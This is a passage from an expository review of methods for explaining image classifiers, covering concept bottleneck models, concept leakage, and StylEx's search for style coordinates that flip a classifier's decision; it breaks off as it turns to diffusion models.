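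Even so, the drawing network may rely on activations that the classifier's final layer ignores. To discourage this, Gat and colleagues measure how sensitive each network is to each neuron. They add normally distributed noise to the neuron's value and compute

$$I_i(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h'(z)^2}{h(z)}\right]$$

where $h(z)$ is the network's output as a function of that neuron and $h'(z)$ is its slope. This quantity, the functional Fisher information, is large when the output changes steeply compared with its size. Each network gets a list with one such number per neuron, and the drawing network's training loss includes a penalty proportional to one over the dot product of the two lists. The penalty shrinks when both networks are sensitive to the same neurons.

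With the penalty, the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 when they are proportional, rose from 0.43 to 0.84 for smiling, from 0.37 to 0.80 for attractiveness and from 0.51 to 0.85 for big lips. This is a weak test because the training rewards almost exactly this similarity. It also shows only which neurons matter to the two networks, not whether they have the same effect in both. A neuron could be evidence of a smile in the classifier but control beards in the drawing network. The paper's illustration is more relevant, though it shows only one face. After the flip, an unsmiling face gained a smile with visible teeth when the drawing network had been trained with the penalty, and stayed unsmiling when it had not.

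The main numerical results are these:

| Attribute | Accuracy, original layer | Accuracy, rebuilt layer | Same prediction from both | Prediction changed by flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 92.10% | 91.80% | 98.08% | 98.86% |
| Attractive | 79.08% | 78.66% | 95.98% | 97.08% |
| Big lips | 85.20% | 80.33% | 89.70% | 92.13% |

Only the last column involves an intervention. The fall from 85.20% to 80.33% for big lips comes from compressing the layer into bits and rebuilding it, with no bits flipped. The loss is larger than it looks because about 70% of the photographs lack the attribute, so always answering "no" would already be about 70% accurate. With the rebuilt layer, the classifier also gives a different answer for about one photograph in ten, so an explanation based on that layer describes a noticeably less accurate classifier than the original.

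The meaning of the last column depends on how many bits were flipped, and the paper's wording on this varies. In the related work discussion, Gat and colleagues write that they study "a single flip". Their results, however, count how often the prediction changes when "the discrete representation is flipped", which most naturally means inverting every bit at once. They give no results for individual bits. The 98.86%, 97.08% and 92.13% are therefore best read as results for the whole code.

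Inverting a whole code can change the prediction far more often than flipping one bit. Suppose the code has 11 bits, all combinations are equally common, and the prediction follows the majority. Inverting the whole code always changes the prediction, but flipping a given bit changes it only when the other ten are evenly split, which happens about a quarter of the time. More generally, if the final logit is a weighted sum of the bits, with each bit counted as +1 or −1, inverting them all reverses the logit's sign whatever the weights are.

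Inverting the whole code changed 98.86% of predictions, which shows that the bits together retain what the final layer needs. It doesn't show which bits matter, or that any of them stands for age or sex. The inverted code may also be one that no photograph would produce. If flipping one fixed bit had changed as many predictions, that bit would nearly determine the classifier's decision, and the two pictures would be a good guide to what goes with it.

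The pictures from flipped codes are still suggestive. Faces that the classifier rated attractive became older, the big-lips faces changed skin colour, and the smiling faces changed apparent sex. But the drawing network produces similar faces whatever the input. From photographs of three people who differed in age, sex and skin colour, it drew roughly the same young woman. Gat and colleagues explain that the last hidden layer keeps mostly what is relevant to the label, so the drawing network has to make up the rest.

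The generator will add whatever features usually go with the label. Women smile more often than men in CelebA, so it would tend to make a smiling face look feminine even if the classifier didn't use sex.

The same doubt applies to Gat and colleagues' experiment with deliberate bias. They trained two smile classifiers, one on photographs in which 70% of the smiling faces were women's and one on photographs in which 70% were men's. For smiling photographs, the drawings from the first classifier looked feminine and those from the second masculine. For unsmiling photographs, the pattern reversed. The reported comparison uses each system's drawings from its unaltered code, with no bits flipped. If each drawing network learned from the same skewed photographs as its classifier, the difference between their drawings might reflect the photographs alone.

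A check with edited photographs is better evidence, because the classifiers were given the same pictures that the reader sees. Gat and colleagues edited photographs with StyleCLIP, which changes images according to a text prompt, and ran the classifiers on the results. Changing the apparent sex of one unsmiling person raised the probability of "smiling" from 0.05 to 0.58, and the reverse edit on a smiling person lowered it from 0.82 to 0.03. Making faces older or younger changed the attractiveness score less, from 0.60 to 0.40 in one case and from 0.28 to 0.51 in another. These are single examples, and StyleCLIP may have altered the mouth along with the sex.

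### Translating a layer without losing anything

In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) assume that looking for meaning in single neurons is a mistake. They cite earlier studies that found that networks represent a concept as a pattern over many neurons, and that one neuron takes part in several concepts. They therefore leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network to translate a hidden layer's activations into a few *factors*. Each factor is a block of several numbers meant to represent one concept. An extra block, the residual, holds whatever the named concepts leave out.

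The translator is an *invertible* network, meaning its input can be recovered exactly from its output. A standard building block of such networks leaves half of its input numbers unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. To invert the block, one reads the unchanged half from the output, recomputes the scale and shift, and undoes them. If nobody edits the factors, translating back gives the original activations, so the classifier loses no accuracy. Compressing a layer into bits, by contrast, can reduce accuracy, as the big-lips classifier showed.

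Invertibility alone doesn't give the factors any meaning. That comes from pairs of images that share a concept, for example two 3s in different colours. For a pair $a$ and $b$ that share concept $F$, Esser and colleagues model the factors of the second image as

$$\tilde z^b_F \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sigma_{ab}\,\tilde z^a_F,\ (1-\sigma_{ab}^2)\mathbf{1}\big), \qquad \tilde z^b_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \mathbf{1}) \ \text{ for } k \neq F$$

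When $\sigma_{ab}$ is near 1, the two images must have nearly the same value of factor $F$, while their other factors are unrelated. The training loss for factor $F$ divides the squared mismatch by $1-\sigma_{ab}^2$, so at $\sigma_{ab}=0.9$ a mismatch counts about five times as much as it would without the division. Another term, the logarithm of how much the translator stretches or shrinks space, prevents the translator from lowering the loss by shrinking everything to zero.

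Pairs take less work to make than it might seem. For "roundness", a user drew one sketch with mostly round curves and another with mostly angular ones. A style-transfer program then redrew every training image in both styles.

Esser and colleagues also have to choose the size of each block, which they estimate from how strongly the activations of paired images correlate. For coloured handwritten digits and a layer of 64 neurons, this method assigned 22 numbers to the digit and 11 to the colour in a digit classifier, compared with 12 and 19 in an autoencoder, which must reproduce the colour. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions, but the two networks differ in the direction one would expect.

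To find out what the classifier responds to, they change one factor in small random steps while keeping the others fixed, then translate the result back into activations and run the rest of the classifier on them. In the digit classifier, which was about 97% accurate, changing the digit factor changed the predicted digit, while changing the colour factor hardly affected it. ResNet-50, a larger network they trained on animal faces, was sensitive to roundness but not to greyness.

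These results are about blocks of numbers, so they also don't show what any single coordinate does. The advantage over inverting a whole code of bits is that the training pairs tie each block to a concept beforehand. But the classifier experiments produce no images, because a classifier has no decoder. Esser and colleagues do generate edited faces with autoencoders, where correlated attributes are again a problem. They found a "beard" direction by averaging the difference between faces with and without beards. Moving along it also changed the person's apparent sex in three of the four examples shown.

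### Giving each unit a name

A more direct approach is to label concepts in the training data and assign each one its own neuron. The labels then determine which neuron stands for which concept, which training without labels generally cannot do. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks. The method resizes one layer of a classifier to have one neuron per concept and adds a loss that trains each neuron to predict its concept. The later layers compute the final answer from these neurons alone.

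They tested it on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify birds in CUB, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, from 112 concepts such as wing colour. The best bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. They graded the x-rays slightly better and misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

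A person can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a bone spur reported by the model is an artefact, she can overwrite the bone-spur neuron with the true value, and the later layers recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's predicted concept values with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale from 0 to 3.

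For the birds, it is less obvious what value to write into the neuron, because the final layer takes concept logits as input and a certain "yes" corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the neuron's training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the part was visible. Accuracy again improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups. They call these results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species share the same labels.

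How the model learned matters as much as how well it predicts concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

- *Independent*: the later layers learn from the true concept labels.
- *Sequential*: the concept neurons learn first, and the later layers then learn from their predictions.
- *Joint*: everything learns at once, with a weight that sets the importance of the concepts.

The independent model did best when all ten x-ray concepts were corrected, because its later layers had learned from true values, but it did slightly worse than the others without corrections. In a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error.

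A correction changes only the model's estimate of a concept, not the knee itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which often accompanies arthritis without causing it. If a knee is swollen, correcting the model's estimate of swelling can make its arthritis grade more accurate, even though inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause arthritis.

### When a unit carries more than its name

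The increased error in the joint model points to a general problem called *concept leakage*. Training makes the "bone spur" neuron predict bone spurs, but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, give the clearest demonstration that concept units can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They built a model with two concept units, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and used it to tell odd digits from even ones on data that contained no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, so the model should have done no better than a 50% guess, but it reached 69% accuracy. Joint training did not cause this, because the concept units had finished learning before the odd-or-even task was introduced.

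The information was in how far above 0 each "no" output was. A unit that outputs probabilities gives a slightly higher value to a digit that looks a little like a 4 than to one that looks nothing like it. The output of the "is a 4" unit correlated with the main direction in which the digit images vary (−0.72), and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Rounding each unit's output to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in this example. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about an image.

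Because of this, correcting a unit can make a right answer wrong. Suppose the unit "hooked beak" outputs 0.95 for one hook-beaked species and 0.70 for another, and the final layer has learned to tell them apart by that difference. Both outputs correctly indicate a hooked beak, but setting the unit to its true value of 1 for a bird of the second species makes the model classify it as the first.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing the unit with its label. If $c_i$ is the true concept, $\hat c_i$ the unit's value and $y$ the class, the *concepts-task leakage* of the unit is

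$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, as before. It is positive when the unit says more about the class than the concept itself does. A second score does the same for what one unit reveals about the other concepts.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't detect the problem. On images of simple three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. Both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced the models' predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts from the start, while the other's accuracy was 67.4 percentage points lower than that layer's. Across eight datasets and settings, the leakage score's correlation with this shortfall ranged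 from 0.49 to 0.84, which makes it a useful but far from perfect warning.

One cause is too little weight on the concepts. Another is a concept list that omits something the task requires. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so the "tumour grade" unit may learn to encode evidence of spread as well. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that evidence too.

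Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these models have no real bottleneck because training doesn't limit what information a unit holds. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still predict its concept. They propose an extra penalty that makes the unit predictable from the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, whatever else the image contains. These targets also provide the value to use when correcting the unit, whereas the value given by the percentile rule may not be typical of images that have the concept.

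To test for leakage, they withheld some attributes from the concept list and measured how much the concept layer reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the listed concepts reveal. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with one under their strongest penalty.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
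| MPI3D (a robot arm holding objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the ordinary model got nearly everything right using concepts that contain little information about the answer, so its accuracy must have come mostly from leaked information. The penalty removed the leak, and accuracy fell. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard this drop as a defect, because the lower accuracy is what the named concepts can support. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced the leakage, so it can't be relied on to prevent leakage with real photographs.

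They also tested corrections on the three photographic datasets. In ordinary models, correcting more concepts sometimes increased the error. Corrections helped models with a weak or medium penalty the most, except on the animal dataset, where leakage was already low and all methods did about equally well.

### Correcting some units but not others

Named units are not mere decoration. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a useful control on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on the birds. The intervention raises every unit whose concept is present in the image. The control raises the same number of units but shuffles which concept belongs to which unit. The benefit depended on the correct matching, so it can't come merely from pushing some units up. (A unit could pass this test and still leak, since it only has to carry its own concept better than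 a random unit does.)

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with a penalty on surplus information became steadily more accurate with each additional group of concepts corrected. Models that round every concept to yes or no leak little surplus information, but they started with far lower accuracy and improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to eliminate leakage, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model that can use only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. A model limited to 22 concepts identified 47.61% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.31% and predicted the concepts about as well.

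Corrections can still be useful in a model with extra units if the model is trained to respond to them. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga also computes the task loss with every named unit set to its true value, and gives this *intervention loss* a large weight. Models that had hardly responded to corrections then improved as they received more of them. The named units also regained their influence. On average, 4.31 of the five units weighted most heavily for each species were also in the strict model's top five, compared with 2.01 without the intervention loss and 4.45 between two strict models trained from different random starts. However, this comparison covers only the five largest weights, and the jump from 47.61% to 73.31% is a measure of how much the 22 names leave unexplained.

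In one of these experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network and set them to the concept values when computing the intervention loss, but didn't penalise them for predicting the concepts badly. The neurons still came to predict the concepts, with an average score of about 81%, where 50% is chance. The network seems to have learned what each neuron should mean from the effects of setting it.

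Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when two conditions hold. The unlabelled units contain what the named concepts miss (sufficiency), and the information about each named concept is in the unit that a correction changes (localisation). *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can still increase the expected squared error by any chosen amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

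The trouble arises because a correction changes the named unit but not the unlabelled ones. For example, a model might add 2 to its severity score for a bone spur. It tends to miss spurs in one kind of x-ray, and an unlabelled unit has learned to add the missing 2 for those images, so the score is right even though the concept is wrong. When the radiologist corrects the concept, the model adds 2 for the same spur twice, and the score is 2 too high.

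The theorem's "any chosen amount" of harm is somewhat less alarming than it sounds, because it refers to squared error, which has no upper limit. In the construction, a correction affects only the inputs where the model misread the concept, so accuracy can fall by at most $p$, the probability of a misreading. Espinosa Zarlenga had also conceded that no property of the units alone can ensure useful corrections, because the result depends on how the later layers use the units.

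The experiments challenge the proposed remedy more seriously. The intervention loss trains a model for the case where all its concepts are corrected, but a busy expert will correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts, trained models on each list, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point was higher than before the first correction.

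With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss by 0.0019. But 91.2% of the orders contained a harmful point, counting even the slightest increase in loss, and the loss at its worst averaged 0.0054 above its starting value. These changes are small, but they are averages over many photographs, so an order that counts as harmless can still worsen the predictions for some of them. Harm was greater when the concept list explained less of the task.

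Verghese and colleagues then added a loss that penalises any single correction that worsens the prediction. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4% and the average worst increase fell to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting one concept can do harm even if the list of concepts covers everything the task needs. If a related concept is left unchanged, the later layers may receive a combination that never appeared in training, such as a bird with black wings and no dark colouring. Naming the units therefore doesn't remove the risk that Harradon and colleagues saw in setting activations by hand.

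## How does StylEx find single style coordinates that change a decision?

StylEx, which Lang and colleagues presented in *Explaining in Style*, trains a GAN around a finished classifier, changes the generator's units one at a time, and keeps the few that change the classifier's output most. A person then looks at the pictures and decides what each of those units controls. Unlike concept bottlenecks, which need a label for every concept, StylEx needs no concept labels, and it works on photographs of faces, animals, leaves and retinas. Some VAEs also work without labels, but they have mostly been used to explain classifiers of small, simple images.

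### StyleSpace

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that first converts its random code into an intermediate code $w$, usually of 512 numbers. Each layer that draws the picture then converts $w$ into a list of *style coordinates*, one for each of the layer's channels. A channel is a grid of activations covering the whole picture. Its style coordinate rescales the weights attached to it, so the channel contributes more or less to the result. The style coordinates of all the layers together make up *StyleSpace*.

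Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, counted 9,088 style coordinates in a generator of 1,024 × 1,024 pixel faces, of which 3,040 affect only colour. To test whether single coordinates match single attributes, they generated 500,000 faces, scored them with 40 attribute classifiers, and trained further models to predict the attributes from the codes. Their disentanglement score is 1 if every coordinate affects at most one attribute. It was 0.31 for the random code, 0.54 for $w$ and 0.75 for StyleSpace. Their completeness score is 1 if every attribute depends on at most one coordinate, and it was 0.21, 0.57 and 0.87 for the same three codes. StyleSpace probably scores higher than $w$ because each number in $w$ influences whole layers, while a style coordinate influences one channel.

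Wu and colleagues found at least one single-coordinate control for 16 of 26 facial attributes. "Young" had none, but wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each did. These separate controls are useful for explaining an age classifier because they split its decision into parts that a person can see.

However, Wu and colleagues chose the coordinates for an attribute by comparing pictures, without changing any coordinate to test its effect. They took faces with an attribute such as grey hair and ranked the coordinates by how far and how consistently their values differed from the average over all faces. Ten to thirty examples were usually enough. If this ranking were applied to a classifier's classes, any coordinate that correlates with a class would rank highly, so a lipstick coordinate would rank highly for "woman" even if the classifier ignored lips.

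The other difficulty, mentioned earlier, is that a generator trained without the classifier may not generate the features the classifier uses. Lang and colleagues found an extreme case with diabetic macular oedema (DME), a swelling at the centre of the retina that goes with small deposits and bleeds visible in retinal photographs. When they trained an ordinary StyleGAN on such photographs, the classifier labelled all the generated images "healthy".

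### Training the generator around the classifier

StylEx keeps the classifier fixed and trains an encoder, a generator and a discriminator together. Each training image $x$ goes through three steps:

1. The encoder $E$ turns the image into a code $w = E(x)$.
2. The system appends the classifier's output, $C(x)$, to the code. This *conditions* the generator on the output.
3. The generator $G$ converts the extended code into style coordinates and draws the re-encoded image $x' = G(w, C(x))$.

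Training minimises a sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the usual GAN loss, which is high when the discriminator correctly classifies generated pictures as generated. The regularisation loss $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$, a standard part of StyleGAN2, encourages equal-sized steps in the code to change the picture by similar amounts.

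The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ keeps $x'$ close to $x$ and has three parts. The first is the pixel difference, $\|x'-x\|_1$. The second, LPIPS, compares the images' features in a separate pretrained network, a comparison that matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The third is the difference between the codes, $\|E(x')-E(x)\|_1$.

The classifier loss is the divergence between the classifier's outputs on the two images:

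$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of DME. If the re-encoded image has lost its lesions and gets 0.1, the classifier loss is 1.76. If the re-encoded image instead gets 0.8, the loss is only 0.04. The two versions might differ in very few pixels, so the pixel loss would barely distinguish them.

No term in this sum rewards a single coordinate for changing the output. The classifier loss requires only that the whole re-encoded image get the same output as the original. The method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, by contrast, rewards a few chosen units for their influence. If the influence in StylEx is concentrated in a handful of coordinates, that is because StyleSpace tends to separate attributes.

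Training StylEx takes a lot of computation. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style* report that Lang and colleagues needed about a week on eight graphics processors, and every new kind of image needs a new generator. Their own reduced version, for 32 × 32 pixel images of handwritten 8s and 9s, took nine hours to train and did not always converge. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025) use diffusion models instead in *Explaining in Diffusion*.

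### The AttFind search

After training, a search called AttFind looks for the coordinates that matter to the classifier. For a class $y$, such as "cat", it works as follows:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier assigns to $y$, and encode them.
2. For every image, move each coordinate up by a fixed amount, and separately down, regenerate the picture each time, and record how far the logit for $y$ falls.
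3. Average the falls over the images. Discard a coordinate if moving it up and moving it down both lower the logit on average.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average fall.
5. Remove the images whose logit fell by more than a threshold $t$ under that change, since the selected coordinate already explains them.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the remaining images and coordinates, until no images are left or the list has reached a chosen length.

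The following table uses invented numbers to show how much changing each of three style coordinates lowers the cat logit for three photographs that a classifier labels "cat". A negative entry means the logit rose. The threshold is 2.

| Image | $s_1$ up | $s_1$ down | $s_2$ up | $s_2$ down | $s_3$ up | $s_3$ down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −2.5 | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | 2.6 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
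| C | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 2.2 | −1.5 |
| Mean | 2.0 | −1.6 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Raising $s_1$ has the largest mean effect, 2.0, so AttFind selects it first. This lowers the logit by more than 2 for A and B, so both leave the set, leaving only C. For C, raising $s_2$ lowers the logit by 0.1 and raising $s_3$ lowers it by 2.2. AttFind therefore selects $s_3$, removes C and stops. It never selects $s_2$, which had the second-highest mean at the start, because $s_2$ works on the same images as $s_1$. Ranking by the first round's means alone would have returned $s_1$ and $s_2$ and left C unexplained.

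An image can leave the set without changing its label. If C's cat logit started at 4.0, a drop of 2.2 would leave it at 1.8, and a yes-or-no classifier would still give "cat" a probability of 0.86.

The search can also miss coordinates that affect the classifier. Because it ranks coordinates by their average effect, it misses effects that cancel across images. Step 3 discards others. For example, if both widening and narrowing a cat's pupils lowered the cat score, step 3 would discard the pupil coordinate even though the classifier responds to it.

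Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt the age model in a different programming framework and found the same top four coordinates: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. They used the published weights, so their result confirms the search but not the training.

### Explaining one image

The coordinates with the largest average effect may not be the ones that matter for a particular photograph. Lang and colleagues describe two ways of choosing coordinates for one image.

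*Independent* selection changes each coordinate by itself and returns those with the largest effects. *Subset* selection builds a combination by keeping the most effective change, measuring the other coordinates again, and adding the next most effective change, repeating these steps until the label flips. This greedy procedure avoids testing every combination, of which there are 1,024 for just ten coordinates.

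The second measurement matters because the effects of two coordinates don't always sum. Suppose image A in the table starts with a logit of 4.0, which falls to 1.0 when only $s_1$ is raised and to 1.6 when only $s_2$ is raised. If the effects summed, raising both would bring the logit to −1.4 and flip the label. But if both coordinates alter the area around the eyes, raising $s_2$ after $s_1$ might lower the logit by only another 0.3, to 0.7, and the label would stay "cat". Selecting the coordinates independently would not reveal this overlap.

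For one face, van de Geijn and colleagues found that the five strongest independent changes were glasses, white hair, neck coverage, a receding hairline and "shiny white hair". Two of these involve white hair, so five coordinates may represent fewer than five distinct features. Skin pigmentation, which ranked first over the whole dataset, was not among the five. In an example from *Explaining in Style*, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect on the output but together flipped the label.

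### Do people see the same attribute?

A coordinate is useful as an explanation only if people can tell what it changes. Lang and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each question began with two animations of the same coordinate changing in different pictures. The worker then saw two more animations, one of that coordinate and one of another, and had to choose the one that showed the same change. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

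They ran the test on the top six coordinates from StylEx and on the top six that Wu and colleagues' ranking finds in an ordinary StyleGAN2:

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' ranking | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.960 |
| Perceived age | 0.850 | 0.983 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| Cats or dogs | 0.650 | 0.933 |

For cats and dogs, the raw scores understate the gap between the two methods. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the change, they recognised it about 87% of the time with StylEx and 30% with the older ranking. For leaves, the two methods did equally well.

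Other participants saw one coordinate change and described it in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, every participant's description included the same word. For example, all six people who saw the age classifier's third-ranked coordinate mentioned glasses. With the older ranking, the descriptions all shared a word for fewer than half the coordinates.

Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated both parts with 30 people each. The matching scores were nearly the same, at 0.94 for gender and 0.978 for age. When describing the coordinates, at least 70% of people used the same word for eight of the ten, but only 30% mentioned teeth for a coordinate that shows or hides them, and only 37% agreed on "bright" for one that lightens the skin.

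The study shows that people see a consistent change. A coordinate that alters hair and wrinkles together can pass the matching test, but the test doesn't show which of them the classifier uses.

### How often ten coordinates are enough

Lang and colleagues measured influence by altering up to ten of the top coordinates in 1,000 random images per classifier and counting how many images changed label. They compared StylEx with two alternatives that use an ordinary StyleGAN2, one selecting coordinates with Wu and colleagues' ranking and the other with AttFind.

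| Classifier | StylEx | Ordinary GAN, AttFind | Ordinary GAN, older ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas with or without DME | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

For faces, nearly all the improvement comes from the AttFind search, because an ordinary face generator already produces beards, lipstick and glasses. For retinas, all of it comes from training the generator with the classifier, because no search can find signs of disease in a generator that produces only healthy eyes. For leaves, the improvement required both. The leaf results also show that a change can be easy to recognise but have little influence on the classifier. People correctly matched the older ranking's leaf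 coordinates 91% of the time, but changing those coordinates flipped the classifier's decision on only 14.6% of the images.

A retina with DME looks much like a healthy one except for a few signs, and StylEx's top four coordinates for that classifier seem to control such signs: fatty deposits called exudates, alone and in clusters, pale "cotton wool" spots, and bleeding. But a cat differs from a dog nearly everywhere, so opening the mouth or folding the ears lowers the cat score but leaves plenty of other evidence for a cat in the picture. Lang and colleagues had to change 40 coordinates to flip the classifier's decision on 94% of the pet images.

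An explanation that lists 40 coordinates is too long to keep in mind. Neither the list nor the flip rate shows whether the classifier weighs dozens of separate cues or uses a few broad ones, such as head shape, that the generator spreads over many coordinates.

Large edits can also make images less realistic. In a second replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) trained their own models on three datasets at low resolution. They found that the Fréchet Inception Distance, which increases as generated images become less like real ones, rose with the number of attributes they changed. Some of the cat and dog images whose classification flips after 40 changes may therefore flip partly because they no longer look like normal photographs.

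A high flip rate doesn't require single coordinates. In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) applied the method to classifiers of three conditions in chest x-rays. AttFind searched 3,040 coordinates in 12 hours and found a label-flipping edit for 94% to 96% of the images, depending on the condition. They then replaced the coordinates with eight directions from principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which many numbers vary together. Each direction changes many coordinates at once. This search took five minutes and found a label-flipping edit for 91% to 95% of the images.

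The case for single coordinates therefore depends on whether people can interpret them more easily. Radiologists examined images that Atad and colleagues had edited along three mixed directions for each condition. Every direction introduced at least two of the features that the radiologists had listed beforehand, as we would expect of mixed directions, but the radiologists didn't judge AttFind's coordinates for comparison.

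### Does conditioning build in the answer?

StylEx gives the generator the classifier's output and then reports that some of the generator's coordinates affect that output. This looks circular. Because of the conditioning, each style coordinate has the form

$$s_j = a_j^T w + b_j^T C(x) + c_j$$

where $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$ are learned. If $a_j$ is close to zero, the coordinate is little more than a copy of the classifier's answer, and the classifier loss trains the generator to draw a picture that fits that answer. It would then be no surprise that changing the coordinate changes the decision.

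The method is not fully circular, because the classifier receives only the finished image. If its output changes, the generator must have drawn something that affects it. But the conditioning means a viewer may not be able to identify what that was. Like the network that Gat and colleagues used to draw faces, a generator conditioned on a label is likely to add whatever usually accompanies that label, whether or not the classifier uses it.

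One of the chest x-rays shows how this could mislead. While making a healthy image look like a case of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the generator added a pacemaker. Atad and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. That is plausible, but their generator was also conditioned on the predicted label, so it may have added the device because patients with enlarged hearts often have one. Similar caution applies to later medical uses of StylEx, and the review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* notes that the method is not designed to infer causality.

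He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, avoid the problem by leaving the classifier out. They separate the factors common to images of healthy people and patients from those specific to each group, and swap only the specific ones. They argue that methods that depend on a classifier inherit its biases, such as a reliance on shortcuts. This is a good reason to leave out the classifier when studying the disease, but a weaker one when explaining the classifier, because an explanation should reveal any shortcuts the classifier uses.

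The comparison with an ordinary GAN partly addresses the concern about circularity. For perceived age, AttFind flipped 93.0% of images in a generator that had never received the classifier's output, compared with 93.9% in StylEx, so conditioning can't explain those flips. The retina result is harder to interpret. Without the classifier, the generator collapsed into producing healthy images, which explains the 0.0% flip rate. The 100% rate with the classifier could mean either that the generator had learned to draw lesions or that a coordinate was acting as a switch for the whole diagnosis. The match with known signs of disease supports the first explanation.

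Lang and colleagues removed the conditioning and the classifier loss together, so their results don't show how much each one contributes. Training a retina model with the classifier loss alone would test this. If the model could still flip the classifier's decision on nearly every image, the conditioning would be unnecessary and the objection would be much weaker. Van de Geijn and colleagues had hoped to compare training with and without the classifier, but ran out of time. The digit model they trained was conditioned on a faulty classifier that labelled every image an 8.

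## What changes when the generator is a diffusion or flow model?

StylEx relies on StyleGAN2's list of coordinates, which it can change one at a time. Diffusion models generally produce better and more varied images than GANs, but they have no such list. Most researchers who use them to explain classifiers therefore look for an image close to the original that the classifier would label differently.

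### Making an image out of noise

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. Training takes a real image $x_0$, draws random noise $\varepsilon$ with one value for every value in the image, and mixes the two:

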